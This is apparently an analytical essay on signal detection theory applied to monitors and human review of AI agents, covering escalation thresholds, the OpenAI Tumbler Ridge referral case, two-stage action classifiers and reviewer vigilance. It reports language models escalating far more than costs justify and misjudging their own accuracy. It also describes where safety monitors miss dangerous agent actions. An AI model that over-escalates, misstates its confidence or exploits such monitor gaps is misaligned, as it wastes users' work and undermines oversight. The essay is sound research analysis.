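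The number of extra false alarms for each additional event caught also depends on the shape of the ROC curve. For the second monitor described earlier, which has the same pair of rates but a z-ROC slope of 0.6, that number would be about 455 if the threshold were lowered to catch 90% of events.

A better detector can reduce reviews without missing more cases. In *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings*, Kumari reports OpenAI's claim that, in its early internal evaluations, a new classifier for images of child sexual abuse cut the number of images needing review by 48% and found roughly as many abusive images as the existing system. In the running example, a 48% cut would reduce reviews from 1,079 to 561. Raising the cut-off could achieve that, but would lose about 8 of the 80 hits. Keeping all 80 hits with only 561 reviews would require a d′ of 3.4.

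### The thresholds language models use

Some systems have no separate monitor, and the AI agent decides whether to go ahead or ask a person. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) tested how eight language models from four families make this choice. Each model made a yes-or-no prediction, such as whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking, whether a lender would approve a loan or whether readers would find a comment toxic. The model then received its own prediction and chose whether to act on it or escalate to a human. An event here is a wrong prediction.

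In their model of the decision, a human review costs c_l, a wrong action costs c_w, and a correct action costs nothing. The agent should escalate when its probability of being right is below

τ* = 1 − c_l/c_w.

This is the rule derived above, stated in terms of the probability of being right instead of wrong. An unnecessary review costs c_l. Letting an error through costs c_w but avoids the review's cost, so C_miss is c_w − c_l, and the threshold for the probability of an error is c_l/c_w. If an error costs four times as much as a review, the agent should escalate whenever it is less than 75% sure it is right.

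An agent may escalate too often because it demands too much certainty or because it underestimates its own accuracy. Suppose an agent should escalate when its chance of being correct is below 75%. An agent that uses this threshold but underestimates its accuracy by 10 points will escalate the same cases as an agent with correct estimates and a threshold of 85%, so counting escalations can't distinguish the two.

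DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju separated the models' escalation thresholds from their estimates of their own accuracy by telling them how accurate a prediction was likely to be. For example, they told the models that lenders approved 91% of applicants with credit scores above 700. With the accuracy supplied, differences in how often the models escalated should reflect their thresholds. For each model, the researchers fitted a straight line to the escalation rates at different stated accuracies and took the accuracy at which the line crossed a 50% escalation rate as the model's implicit threshold. They then removed the accuracy information and measured the escalation rate again. If a model now escalated as often as it had at a stated accuracy of 85%, they inferred that it estimated its own accuracy at 85%.

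The implicit thresholds ran from 53% for GPT-5-mini to over 100% for Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. GPT-5-mini therefore behaved as if an error cost about twice as much as a review, and Llama 4 Maverick, at 92%, as if it cost about 12 times as much. Neither size nor family predicted the threshold. The smaller of two Qwen3.5 models had a threshold of 56% and the larger one 81%, while GPT-5-nano's was 91%, far above GPT-5-mini's. A threshold over 100% means that the fitted line still put the escalation rate above 50% at perfect accuracy, which corresponds to no cost ratio. A straight line is a crude summary, though, because several models' escalation rates did not fall steadily as accuracy rose. The prompts in this part of the experiment mentioned no costs, so none of these thresholds was wrong, and they show what an operator gets by default.

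The models' estimates of their own accuracy averaged between 76% and 97%, while their actual accuracy averaged 75% to 80%. They were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. High confidence did not always mean less escalation, since Mixtral 8x7B gave the highest estimates of its own accuracy and still escalated most of the time. The threshold measurements assume that a model relies only on the accuracy stated in the prompt. If it also relies partly on its own estimate, the measured threshold includes some of the miscalibration that the design is meant to remove.

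If a model is overconfident by the same amount everywhere, the operator can correct this by moving the threshold. Li and Steyvers (2025) note in *Beyond Accuracy: How AI Metacognitive Sensitivity improves AI-assisted Decision Making* that simple adjustments to the scores can often repair calibration afterwards, whereas a model that can't rank its right answers above its wrong ones usually needs different training or a different architecture. GPT-5-mini is an intermediate case because its miscalibration varied by task. It estimated its accuracy at 80% on average, close to the actual 78%, but underestimated it by up to 38 points on loans and overestimated it by up to 27 on toxic comments. No single threshold could correct both errors, and an operator who pooled the two tasks would see poor sensitivity.

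### Telling a model the costs

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju next tried to move the thresholds to 75%, the right value when an error costs four times as much as a review. They added a sentence stating this cost ratio, gave the model more room to reason, or did both. The figures are the share of decisions that matched the best policy for that ratio:

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 62.0% | 64.7% |
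| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Stating the costs had almost no effect on Qwen unless it could also reason about them. Reasoning alone made Qwen's predictions more accurate, but it escalated less and its score did not improve. The rows without stated costs need some caution because they score a model against a cost ratio it was not given. The runs with extra reasoning on Qwen and GPT-5-mini also used 50 scenarios per condition instead of 250.

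Fine-tuning (further training on examples) did much better. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked answers showing how to take the accuracy from the prompt, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio and compare the result with the cost of a review. Across four tasks, three ways of wording the costs and six cost ratios from 2 to 50, the trained model's scores were all 100% except one, which was 98.3%. The training had not included one of the tasks, predicting which of two films a viewer would prefer.

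These scores show that the model learned to apply the rule to a number in the prompt, but they are weak evidence of whether it can work out that number itself. Without the sentence giving the accuracy, the model made one up, typically between 75% and 85%, and its score fell to about 84% on the two tasks checked. Even 84% overstates the model's ability, because at a ratio of 50 the threshold is 98% and almost any guess leads to the right decision. At a ratio of 4, where the guess matters, the model was right 48% to 68% of the time.

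In most real systems, nobody can put the probability in the prompt. The monitor in the running example would have to distinguish a command with a 0.5% chance of being an event from one with a 2% chance, since the threshold lies between them. Training a model to apply the threshold correctly does not teach it to make that distinction.

### One known miss

It is hard to tell from a single failure whether an escalation threshold was wrong, as a case at OpenAI shows. In June 2025, the company's automated systems flagged a ChatGPT account for content about violence, and human reviewers examined it. OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police. In February 2026, the account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

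OpenAI's rule at the time was to contact the police if an account indicated "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", according to CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026). The company said the shooter's account did not meet that threshold. It also argued against referring people too readily, because an unannounced police visit can be distressing and referrals raise privacy concerns. The Straits Times' *OpenAI flagged Canada suspect 8 months before mass shooting* relays a *Wall Street Journal* report, based on anonymous sources, that about a dozen employees had debated the case and some had urged leaders to alert the police.

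Two weeks after the attack, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that the company had made its criteria "more flexible", because a user planning imminent violence may not mention the target, means and timing. Under the new criteria, she wrote, OpenAI would refer the same account. She said OpenAI had worked on the criteria with outside experts "several months ago", but Global News asked exactly when the changes took effect and got no answer.

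The new criteria would have caught this miss, but so would any low enough threshold, so catching it does not show that they are better. Whether the old threshold was too high depends on how many harmless accounts looked just as worrying in June 2025. If there were very few, OpenAI could have referred them all without sending the police to many harmless people, and the threshold was at fault. If there were thousands, referring this account and the others like it would have meant sending the police to thousands of people who were never going to attack anyone. The problem would then be that the reviewers could not tell the attacker from the rest, and the remedy would be better evidence or better judgment.

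A miss alone can't settle this, as the running example shows. The monitor with a d′ of 3.17 misses 20 events in 100, and so does a much weaker monitor with a d′ of 2 that escalates 12% of harmless cases. Both are equally likely to miss any given event, so a miss is no evidence about which monitor made it. The monitors differ in their false alarms, with about 1,000 for the stronger and 12,300 for the weaker.

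The change of criteria doesn't settle the question either, because it may have altered both the threshold and sensitivity. Dropping the need for a stated target, means and timing makes referral easier. Mental health and behavioural experts, who O'Leary said now help to assess difficult cases, might notice differences between conversations that other reviewers miss, which would raise sensitivity. A third problem, unrelated to the referral threshold, was that OpenAI learned of the attacker's second account only after her name became public, even though it has a system for detecting banned users who return.

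According to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, OpenAI disclosed how many referrals it made from July to September, but not how many it made in any earlier quarter, how many conversations they came from or how many led to charges. The total of more than 200 could reflect a lower threshold, better detection or more users. Osman (2026), in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*, reports that the Canadian minister asked the company to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year, which would allow a more useful comparison. Such a review would show how many additional referrals the new criteria produce in order to catch this one account. It would not show how many of the people referred were dangerous, and it would leave out every conversation that the automated systems had not flagged.

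### Who sets the costs

The formula requires weighting the harm of a miss relative to the harm of an unnecessary referral, and the people who would be harmed often don't choose the weights. OpenAI, for example, sets its own referral criteria, but an unnecessary referral mostly harms the user and the user's family, and a miss harms the victims.

In The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s ban of Canada school shooter’s account raises scrutiny*, Tracy Vaillancourt, who studies violence prevention at the University of Ottawa, called the decision not to refer the account "a missed opportunity", though she acknowledged the difficulty of protecting privacy. But the human rights lawyer Cynthia Khoo warned against turning AI companies into a private surveillance arm of the police. The Korean lawyer 정 (2026), in *오픈AI의 총기폭력 계정 정지, 신고는 안 했는데⋯*, describes lawsuits by victims' families and by the government of British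 Columbia, which wants a court to order changes in how OpenAI handles conversations that suggest violence. He points out that a company may have a legal duty to report a case even if it falls below the company's own threshold. Under Korean law, he adds, a company could face negligence claims if it doesn't report and privacy claims if it does.

"Imminent and credible" does not correspond to any particular probability, which makes it hard to debate the tradeoff it implies between missed attacks and unneeded referrals. A numerical threshold would make that tradeoff explicit. A rule to call the police only when the chance of an attack is at least 10% implies that a missed attack is nine times as bad as an unneeded referral, which few people would defend for a mass shooting. If a missed attack were 10,000 times as bad, a referral would be justified at a chance of one in 10,001, but few people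 would support that threshold if they considered how many police visits it would produce.

When the parties can't agree on a ratio, they can still compare the results of using each one. Suppose one person thinks a miss in the running example is as bad as 100 false alarms, and another thinks it is as bad as 1,000. The first would choose a threshold that yields about 80 hits and 1,040 false alarms, and the second would choose one that yields 94 hits and 5,700 false alarms. They disagree about whether 14 more hits are worth some 4,600 more reviews, which is a more concrete question than how bad a miss is. They could also compromise on a ratio of 316, midway between the two on a multiplicative scale. If each person measures total harm by weighting misses and false alarms with their own ratio, the compromise would put it a little over 20% above the minimum for each of them, compared with 80% to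 110% if they had to accept the other's threshold.

Reviewer capacity often sets the threshold before anyone discusses how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If the reviewers in the running example can handle only 500 cases, the operator does best to send them the 500 with the highest scores, of which about 71 are events. The operator is then acting as if a miss were only 37 times as bad as a false alarm, whatever the official view. An operator who believes the ratio is 95 should hire more reviewers, provided that they cost no more per case than the present ones. About one in 38 of the next cases in the queue is an event, and at a ratio of 95 the rule is to escalate any case with at least a one in 96 chance of being an event.

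Fixed capacity also moves the threshold in the wrong direction when events become more common. Suppose an attack raises the number of events in the 100,000 commands from 100 to 1,000. With a cost ratio of 95, the operator should lower the cut-off until the monitor catches 94% of events, which would take about 6,400 reviews. But if the operator can review only 500 commands, the additional events take up some of those reviews, so the cut-off rises and the hit rate falls from 71% to 45%.

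## An automated alarm followed by a human reviewer

After a monitor escalates a command, a human reviewer usually reads it and decides whether to stop it, and the reviewer makes mistakes too. Suppose the reviewer in the running example has a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5% (a d′ of 2.93 and a *c* of 0.18) and sees only the 1,079 commands that the monitor escalates. An event now counts as caught only if both the monitor and the reviewer flag it.

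| | Events | Harmless cases |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor lets it through | 20 | 98,901 |
| Monitor escalates, reviewer lets it through | 8 | 949 |
| Both call it an event | 72 | 50 |

The pair has 72 hits, 28 misses and about 50 false alarms. Its d′ is 3.87, higher than either member's, and the share of stops that are unnecessary drops from 92.6% to 41%. But its *c* is 1.35, a much stronger bias against stopping a command than the monitor or the reviewer has alone.

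The reviewer cannot raise the hit rate above the monitor's 80%, because 20 of the events never reach a person. The pair's hit rate is the monitor's multiplied by the reviewer's, 0.80 × 0.90, or 72%. A reviewer who read all 100,000 commands without a monitor would catch 90 events, but would also raise 4,995 false alarms and have to read more than ninety times as many commands.

The multiplication assumes that the monitor and the reviewer make their errors independently. But the harmless commands that reach the reviewer are the ones the monitor wrongly flagged, and the reviewer may well misjudge them too. If the reviewer's false-alarm rate is 5% on ordinary commands but 20% on these, the pair will produce 200 false alarms instead of 50. An operator should therefore measure a reviewer's rates on escalated cases rather than on a general test.

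### Setting the alarm for the pair

The analysis of such pairs goes back to *Systems with Human Monitors* (Sorkin and Woods, 1985). Sorkin and Woods had in mind flight decks, power-plant control rooms and automated factories, where an automatic alarm calls on a human operator to check what is happening. They treated the machine and the operator as two detectors with partly correlated noise. Designers usually chose the threshold that gave the best mix of hits and false alarms for the alarm alone, but Sorkin and Woods showed that this threshold was not the best one for the pair.

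Adding a reviewer is one reason to lower the monitor's cut-off, because false alarms then do less harm. Without a reviewer, every false alarm stops a harmless command, whereas with one, only one in twenty does, though each takes two minutes to review. To get the pair back up to 80 hits, the operator could lower the cut-off until the monitor catches 89 events, which would raise the number of reviews from 1,079 to about 2,660.

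However, reviewers may perform worse with a longer queue. If the extra false alarms reduced the reviewer's hit rate from 90% to 81%, the pair would again catch only 72 events, and the reviewer would have two and a half times as much work. Sorkin and Woods found that the pair's performance depended heavily on how the alarm's threshold interacted with the operator's strategy, so it isn't safe to assume that the reviewer will perform the same after the threshold changes.

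### How far an alarm should move the reviewer

The monitor escalates 80% of events and 1% of harmless cases, so an alarm multiplies the odds of an event by 80 and raises the chance that the command is an event from 0.1% to 7.4%. Silence multiplies the odds by 0.20/0.99, or about 0.2, and lowers the chance to 0.02%. A reviewer who knows this should require much less evidence of danger after an alarm than after silence. Robinson and Sorkin proposed this *contingent-criterion* model in 1985.

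The threshold formula from the previous section gives the size of the shift, with the chance of an event after the alarm, or after silence, in place of the base rate. The odds after an alarm are about 396 times the odds after silence, so for a reviewer with a d′ of 2.93 the two criteria should lie ln(396)/2.93 = 2.0 apart, whatever the costs. If a miss is 95 times as bad as a false alarm, the ideal reviewer would do the following:

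| The monitor's verdict | Chance of an event | Ideal *c* | Hits | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 7.4% | −0.69 | 79 of 80 | 221 of 999 |
| Silence | 0.02% | 1.35 | 11 of 20 | 242 of 98,901 |

A reviewer who read every case in this way would catch 90 events and raise 463 false alarms. Without a monitor, the reviewer catches the same number of events but raises more than ten times as many false alarms. Operators rarely have people read the cases that raised no alarm, because finding each of the 11 events in the second row would take about 9,000 reviews.

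People shift their criterion in the right direction in response to an automated aid, but not far enough. In *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, Bartlett and McCarley (2017) had 113 people judge whether images made of random dots were mostly orange or mostly blue. Participants first saw how an automated aid with a d′ of 3 had classified the image, and were told that the aid was right 93% of the time. In all three experiments, their criterion for answering "orange" was about 1.3 lower when the aid had classified the image as orange than when it had classified it as blue. The ideal shift, calculated from the published differences, was 2.6 to 2.8.

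The aid raised people's d′ by about 0.5, but they still did worse than the aid alone. They got about 90% of the images right, and would have got 93% right by copying the aid. The results hardly changed in the third experiment, where people also won or lost points for each answer.

Bartlett and McCarley point out that the half-sized shift could arise without any change in criterion, because someone who copies the aid on some trials and ignores it on the rest will also appear biased towards its verdicts. Tikhomirov, Bartlett and colleagues (2023) compared the two explanations in *Identifying inefficient strategies in automation-aided signal detection* and found that a mixture fitted best, in which people sometimes shift their criterion too little and sometimes defer to the aid.

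A reviewer who defers to the alarm isn't checking it. If the reviewer in the running example upheld three in ten alarms without reading the command, the pair's hits would rise from 72 to 74, but its false alarms would rise from 50 to 335.

Making the aid more reliable does not solve the problem by itself. In *Leaving money on the table*, Munoz Gomez Andrade, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) tested 127 people with aids of different reliability on easier and harder tasks. People fell furthest short of the ideal when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest, the conditions in which they had the most to gain from following the aid.

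### Compliance, reliance and crying wolf

The human-factors researcher Joachim Meyer distinguished two ways of depending on an alarm. *Compliance* is acting on the alarm when it sounds, and *reliance* is assuming that nothing is wrong when it is silent. False alarms tend to reduce compliance, and misses tend to reduce reliance. A reviewer who sees only escalated cases has no choice about reliance, because the system treats every case that doesn't trigger the alarm as harmless.

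The loss of compliance after many false alarms is called the *cry-wolf effect*. It could easily arise in the running example, where a reviewer who dismissed every alarm unread would be right 92.6% of the time. However, some of the effect is optimal under the contingent-criterion model. Suppose events become ten times rarer, so that an alarm is right only 0.8% of the time. At the same cost ratio of 95, the ideal reviewer's criterion after an alarm rises from −0.69 to 0.09, and the hit rate on escalated events falls from 98% to 91%. The false-alarm rate also falls, from 22% to 6%, because the reviewer is still reading the commands. If the reviewer stops reading them, d′ falls.

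For the same reason, a high approval rate does not show that people have stopped paying attention. Before auto mode, Claude Code asked users to approve each command or file change. Anthropic says users accepted 93% of these prompts and that the constant clicking leads to "approval fatigue". The fatigue may be real, but the careful reviewer in the running example, who reads all 100,000 commands, would approve 95% of them.

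Experiments on false alarms have had mixed results. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (2007), Wickens and Colcombe had student pilots keep a cursor on target while watching a traffic display for aircraft on a collision course. Twelve pilots had an alarm that made equal numbers of misses and false alarms, and another twelve had one that made four false alarms for every miss. The two alarms were about equally sensitive, with d′ values of 1.33 and 1.54.

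Pilots who received more false alarms took about a second longer to respond in some conditions, as expected from the cry-wolf effect. But they detected conflicts much better, with a d′ of 3.38 compared with 1.89, and kept the cursor closer to its target. Wickens and Colcombe suggest that pilots who could trust that silence meant no conflict had more attention to spare for the cursor, and that slower responses gave them longer to see how a conflict was developing. They admit that they cannot fully explain the increase in d′. A different small group of pilots used each alarm, so differences between the groups may also have contributed.

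Across four experiments in Colcombe's dissertation, by contrast, people did worse on their concurrent task when the alarm gave more false alarms. Little can be inferred from either result about a monitor for rare events. About 70% of the alarms in the 2007 experiment were correct even at the lower threshold, compared with 7.4% in the running example, and Wickens and Colcombe warn against extending their result to systems where most alarms are false.

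### Alarms that state a likelihood

A yes-or-no alarm discards much of the information in the monitor's ratings. The monitor in the running example escalates the commands it rates 4 or 5. About 35% of the 5s are events, but only 3% of the 4s are. With a plain alarm, the reviewer can tell only that an escalated command has a 7.4% chance of being an event. A *likelihood alarm* distinguishes the two ratings, for instance by marking the 5s as urgent and the 4s as possible.

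The idea dates from 1988, when Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested a display of this kind on people who were tracking a target while checking a set of numbers for a signal. They concluded that such displays could help people divide their attention without necessarily adding to the load. Later results are mixed. Bartlett and McCarley list six studies that found a benefit from graded alarms and two that did not, one of which was the pilot experiment. In their own experiments, adding a numerical rating to each verdict produced no detectable gain over the verdict alone.

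In the most recent test, reported in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* (Zhou, 2026), 18 graduate students searched baggage X-rays for knives, guns and other forbidden items with the help of a simulated detector. The detector was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, with six students assigned to each accuracy. Every student used both a two-level alarm ("danger" or "safe") and a four-level one that added "warning" and "possible safe".

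With the plain alarm, students' d′ rose as the detector became more reliable, and at 90% reliability it was about 11% above the detector's d′ of 2.56. With the four-level alarm at 90% reliability, students' d′ was only 1.87, well below what they would have achieved by copying the detector. Zhou concludes that graded alarms suit weaker detectors and plain alarms suit stronger ones.

The messages can't explain the drop. "Danger" and "warning" together covered exactly the images that the plain alarm marked as dangerous, so a student who ignored the grading would have had the same information as with the plain alarm. The grading also added information. At 90% reliability, the detector missed 3 forbidden items in every 100 images, and 2 of the 3 were among the 9 images marked "possible safe". Checking the images with that mark could help a reviewer find some of the items that a plain alarm misses.

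Zhou suggests that the extra messages caused stress and confusion. The difference was statistically significant, but there were six students at that level, with 30 forbidden items each per type of alarm, so a few unusual students could also have produced much of it. Zhou excluded one student for being less accurate than the detector, even though the experiment was about whether people do worse than the detector. The paper reports d′ but not *c*, so we can't tell how the grading changed the students' willingness to call a bag dangerous. Zhou acknowledges that forbidden items were in 30% of the images, far more than at a real checkpoint.

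In a third mode, the detector hid the "safe" images, so the students checked only the "danger" ones, as the reviewer in the running example does. At 70% reliability, the students never saw 9 of every 30 forbidden items, and in interviews they called this unacceptable. At 90%, they gave this mode the highest trust ratings of the three modes, though most of the differences in trust were not statistically significant.

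### Two stages inside one classifier

The second detector need not be a person. Anthropic's auto mode first runs a quick yes-or-no check with an instruction to err on the side of blocking. Only the actions that fail this check go to a second stage, where the same classifier reads the same input again and reasons before it answers. Anthropic published error rates for the first stage and for the two together, from which the last two columns follow:

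| | False-alarm rate (10,000 real actions) | Miss rate (52 real dangerous actions) | Miss rate (1,000 synthetic data leaks) | d′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stage | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% | 2.9 | −0.07 |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% | 3.6 | 0.85 |

The design follows the advice of Sorkin and Woods. A false-alarm rate of 8.5% would make the first stage a poor monitor on its own, but here a false alarm only leads to some extra computation. The second stage flags 89% of the dangerous actions that reach it and about 5% of the harmless ones, much like the invented reviewer with rates of 90% and 5%.

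A higher criterion explains part of the change, but probably not all of it. Under the equal-width model, raising the first stage's cut-off until its false-alarm rate was 0.4% would leave a hit rate of 59%, whereas the two stages together reach 83%. A single detector could produce both pairs of hit and false-alarm rates if its z-ROC had a slope of 0.43. That is flatter than the lowest slope Cacioli found in language models, 0.52, so it seems more likely that the reasoning adds some sensitivity.

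These values of d′ and *c* are fragile, though, because the hit rate and the false-alarm rate come from different sets of cases. The harmless actions are ordinary traffic, while the dangerous ones come from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards. Dangerous actions that nobody noticed are missing, and those may also be harder for a classifier to detect. The d′ therefore partly measures how different the two sets are. Replacing the 52 real actions with the synthetic data leaks would raise the d′ of the same two stages from 3.6 to 4.2.

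The sample also has only 52 dangerous actions, so an interval around the 17% would be wide. The second stage adds five or six misses. The first stage's 6.6% does not correspond to a whole number of actions (three would be 5.8% and four 7.7%), so it may be an average over several runs.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, it treated "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) as permission to overwrite the history of the shared code. A second stage that reads the same words can easily repeat that mistake. The user has evidence that neither stage has, because they know what the request meant, but the system asks them only after repeated blocks.

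### When the interface moves the criterion

The reviewer's criterion also depends on how the software presents the AI's recommendation. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 people judged whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words. Some had no help. Others got a yes-or-no recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time, either alone, with an explanation, or with tools for exploring other interpretations. A last group got tools for weighing the evidence but no recommendation.

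Accuracy and d′ did not differ significantly between the groups, but *c* did. Without help it was about 1.16, so people were very reluctant to say that the theme was present. A recommendation lowered it by 0.19, a recommendation with tools by 0.21 and a recommendation with an explanation by 0.34. Tools alone lowered it by 0.09, which was not significant. Measuring only accuracy would have missed the change in the kind of errors people made.

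Benk and Miller call this a "hidden bias" and recommend designs that don't change how much evidence people require. But the fall from 1.16 to 0.82 brought people closer to neutral, and whether that is harmful depends on how serious each type of error is. The case for tools without a recommendation is also weaker than it looks, because their effect differed from that of a plain recommendation by only 0.10, and the standard error of such a comparison is about 0.06. Each person made only 20 judgments, so the lack of a significant difference in d′ doesn't establish that sensitivity was equal.

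### Less effort and too little trust

Reviewers can trust a machine too much and stop working, or trust it too little and do everything themselves. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people did some of both. They paid 1,501 people to judge whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true, and showed them an AI's estimate of the probability that each was true. The estimates were calibrated, so about 80% of the statements rated 80% likely to be true were true.

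People spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI's estimate that it was true was 100% than when it was 50%, but this made little difference to the quality of their information. They overruled the AI too often. When its estimate was below 33% or above 69%, they would have been right more often if they had followed it. They overruled it mainly because they were overconfident in their own information, not because they distrusted the AI. Of the statements they called certainly false, 29% were true.

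People did add something when the AI was unsure. At an estimate of 50% they were right 62% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues therefore worked out a design in which the AI decides the cases it is confident about and people decide the rest, and predicted its accuracy and that of several alternatives:

| Who decides | AI's estimate shown to people | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AI when confident, people otherwise | Yes | 75.1% |
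| AI when confident, people otherwise | No | 74.8% |
| People always | Yes | 73.5% |
| People always | No | 67.3% |
| AI always | – | 73.3% |

In a second experiment with new participants, the accuracy of each design that involved people came within 1.6 percentage points of the prediction. When the AI handled the cases it was confident about, showing people its estimates for the remaining cases barely improved accuracy.

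The work is divided as in an escalation system, but these cut-offs would not suit a system that looks for rare events. About 65% of the statements were true, and the design maximises accuracy. In the running example, maximising accuracy would leave the reviewer with almost nothing to read, because even a command rated 5 is probably harmless.

If people give too little weight to an AI's judgment, one alternative is not to show it to them. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, compared the usual arrangement, in which an AI advises a person, with one in which the AI and a person judge each case separately and a second person breaks any tie. They recombined over 41,000 existing judgments from 10 datasets, including skin-cancer diagnosis and deepfake detection. The second arrangement was more accurate in all ten, by 4.45 percentage points overall. When the AI was right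 and the person initially disagreed, the person took its advice only 34% of the time, while an independent tiebreaker sided with it 71% of the time. The tiebreaker rejected only 47% of the AI's mistakes, compared with 80% for the person receiving advice, but the AI was right much more often than it was wrong.

In the running example, this arrangement would catch 95 events with about 345 false alarms if everyone's errors were independent. Unlike review in series, it can catch events the monitor misses, but only because a person reads all 100,000 commands. A version that takes less work would use a second reviewer only when the first dismisses an alarm. The pair's hits would rise from 72 to 79 and its false alarms from 50 to 97, with about 2,040 reviews in total. Lowering the monitor's cut-off to reach 80 hits would take 2,660 reviews. The estimate is optimistic, because Berger and colleagues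 found that people's independent judgments tended to go wrong on the same cases as the AI's, and two reviewers may well miss the same events too.

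## Reviewers who rarely see a real case

The invented reviewer in the running example makes errors at the same rates from the first case to the last. Real reviewers miss a larger share of events when events are rare, and they tend to miss more the longer they work. The two effects are easy to confuse because people looking for rare events usually spend a long time waiting for one.

### More misses when targets are rare

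Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to look for a tool in images made of overlapping, semi-transparent photographs. When half of the images contained a tool, people missed 7% of the tools. When only 1% did, they missed 30% and were much quicker to decide that an image had no tool. Psychologists call this the *low-prevalence effect* (prevalence means base rate), and unlike the cry-wolf effect, it occurs even without an alarm.

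In *Varying target prevalence reveals two, dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, Wolfe and Van Wert (2010) gradually lowered the share of images with a target from 100% to zero over 500 searches, then raised it again over the next 500. People's criterion followed the share with a short delay, while d′ did not change with it. When nearly every image contained a target, people missed very few targets but raised many false alarms.

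Becoming stricter can be the right response to rarity. When the base rate falls from 50% to 1%, the best β rises by a factor of 99, whatever the costs of the two errors. For someone with a d′ of 3, the best *c* therefore rises by ln(99)/3, or 1.5. If the people who searched for tools kept the same d′, their *c* rose by only 0.95 when their misses increased from 7% to 30%. The danger is that their starting threshold may have reflected the wrong costs. Someone who treats both errors as equally bad and adjusts perfectly to rarity ends up with a threshold that suits equal costs, even if a miss is a thousand times worse.

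Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a search in which 40% to 60% of displays contained a target with one in which 1% to 30% did. People's criterion was stricter at the lower rate by 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect. Standard deviations here measure the spread in the data, so this doesn't mean that *c* rose by 1.8. The difference in d′ was 0.13 standard deviations, and its 95% interval included zero. The size of the criterion shift is less certain than its direction. Smaller studies found larger shifts, which may mean that some weak results went unpublished, and fewer than half of about 140 eligible comparisons had enough usable data.

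Experience does not seem to protect people from the effects of rarity. Caruso and colleagues found no significant difference between novices and professionals. They also cite experiments in which radiologists and airport screeners reacted to rarity much as novices do, although early laboratory studies with radiologists had mixed results.

Most of the low rates in these experiments were between 2% and 5%, far above the 0.1% of the running example. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs studied rarer targets using millions of searches from a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The two groups contained different items,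 so part of the gap may be because players had little practice at recognising the rare ones.

The shift also depends on whether reviewers learn the truth about their cases. In the combined data, it was about one standard deviation larger when experimenters told people after every trial whether they had been right. When targets are rare, this feedback mostly confirms that nothing was there, so people learn how rare targets are. Without feedback, the shift can disappear. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments by Lyu and colleagues in which both experts and novices became stricter about a rare type of blood cell only when they got feedback. When people sort items into categories one at a time without feedback, rarity can even have the opposite effect, and they start to count borderline items as members of the rare category.

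Someone who approves an agent's commands seldom learns which approvals were mistakes, and judging a single command is arguably more like sorting than like searching a cluttered image. The laboratory figures may therefore overstate how strict such a reviewer becomes.

An accurate AI aid should weaken the effect, since events are much more common among the cases it flags. It is unclear how well this works in practice. According to a research-grant abstract on Grantome, AI tools have helped less in use than theory predicted. The researchers hypothesized that low prevalence was part of the reason and proposed to test this.

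### Stricter judgment or a shorter search

A person can miss a target by looking at it and judging it harmless, or by giving up before reaching it. Wolfe and Van Wert proposed that when targets are rare, people demand more evidence before calling an item a target and also stop searching sooner. Hit and false-alarm rates alone can't separate these two effects, because a person who looks at fewer items finds fewer targets and also has fewer chances to mistake a harmless item for one.

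Eye tracking gives some evidence of early stopping. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* cites work in which people looked at fewer objects per image as targets became rarer. But attempts to make people search for longer have helped little, according to Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. Forcing people to wait before they answered did not eliminate the effect, and pointing out areas they had not yet looked at did not make their searches more thorough.

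Some of the evidence for stricter judgment comes from two experiments. Taylor and colleagues asked people which item looked most like the target, instead of whether a target was present, and the effect disappeared. Gillies and Kosovicheva then added a second step, in which people said whether the item they had picked was a target, and the effect returned. The search was over by then, so stopping early cannot easily explain why people rejected targets they had already picked out.

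Some misses are closer to slips in pressing the key. After hundreds of "no" answers, people may respond before they have finished looking, and in one experiment those who could correct their last answer caught their mistakes. The mix of causes probably varies with the task. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* disputes that early stopping explains the misses in displays that change over time. A permission prompt is short, so stopping early means approving a command after reading a few words or none.

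### The vigilance decrement

In 1948, the psychologist Norman Mackworth reported that people who watched for occasional brief signals detected fewer of them after the first half hour, a decline called the *vigilance decrement*. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on their performance could reduce or eliminate the decline, but urging them to be attentive made no difference. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews a dispute about the cause of the decline that goes back to 1963, when researchers began to apply signal detection theory to the decrement.

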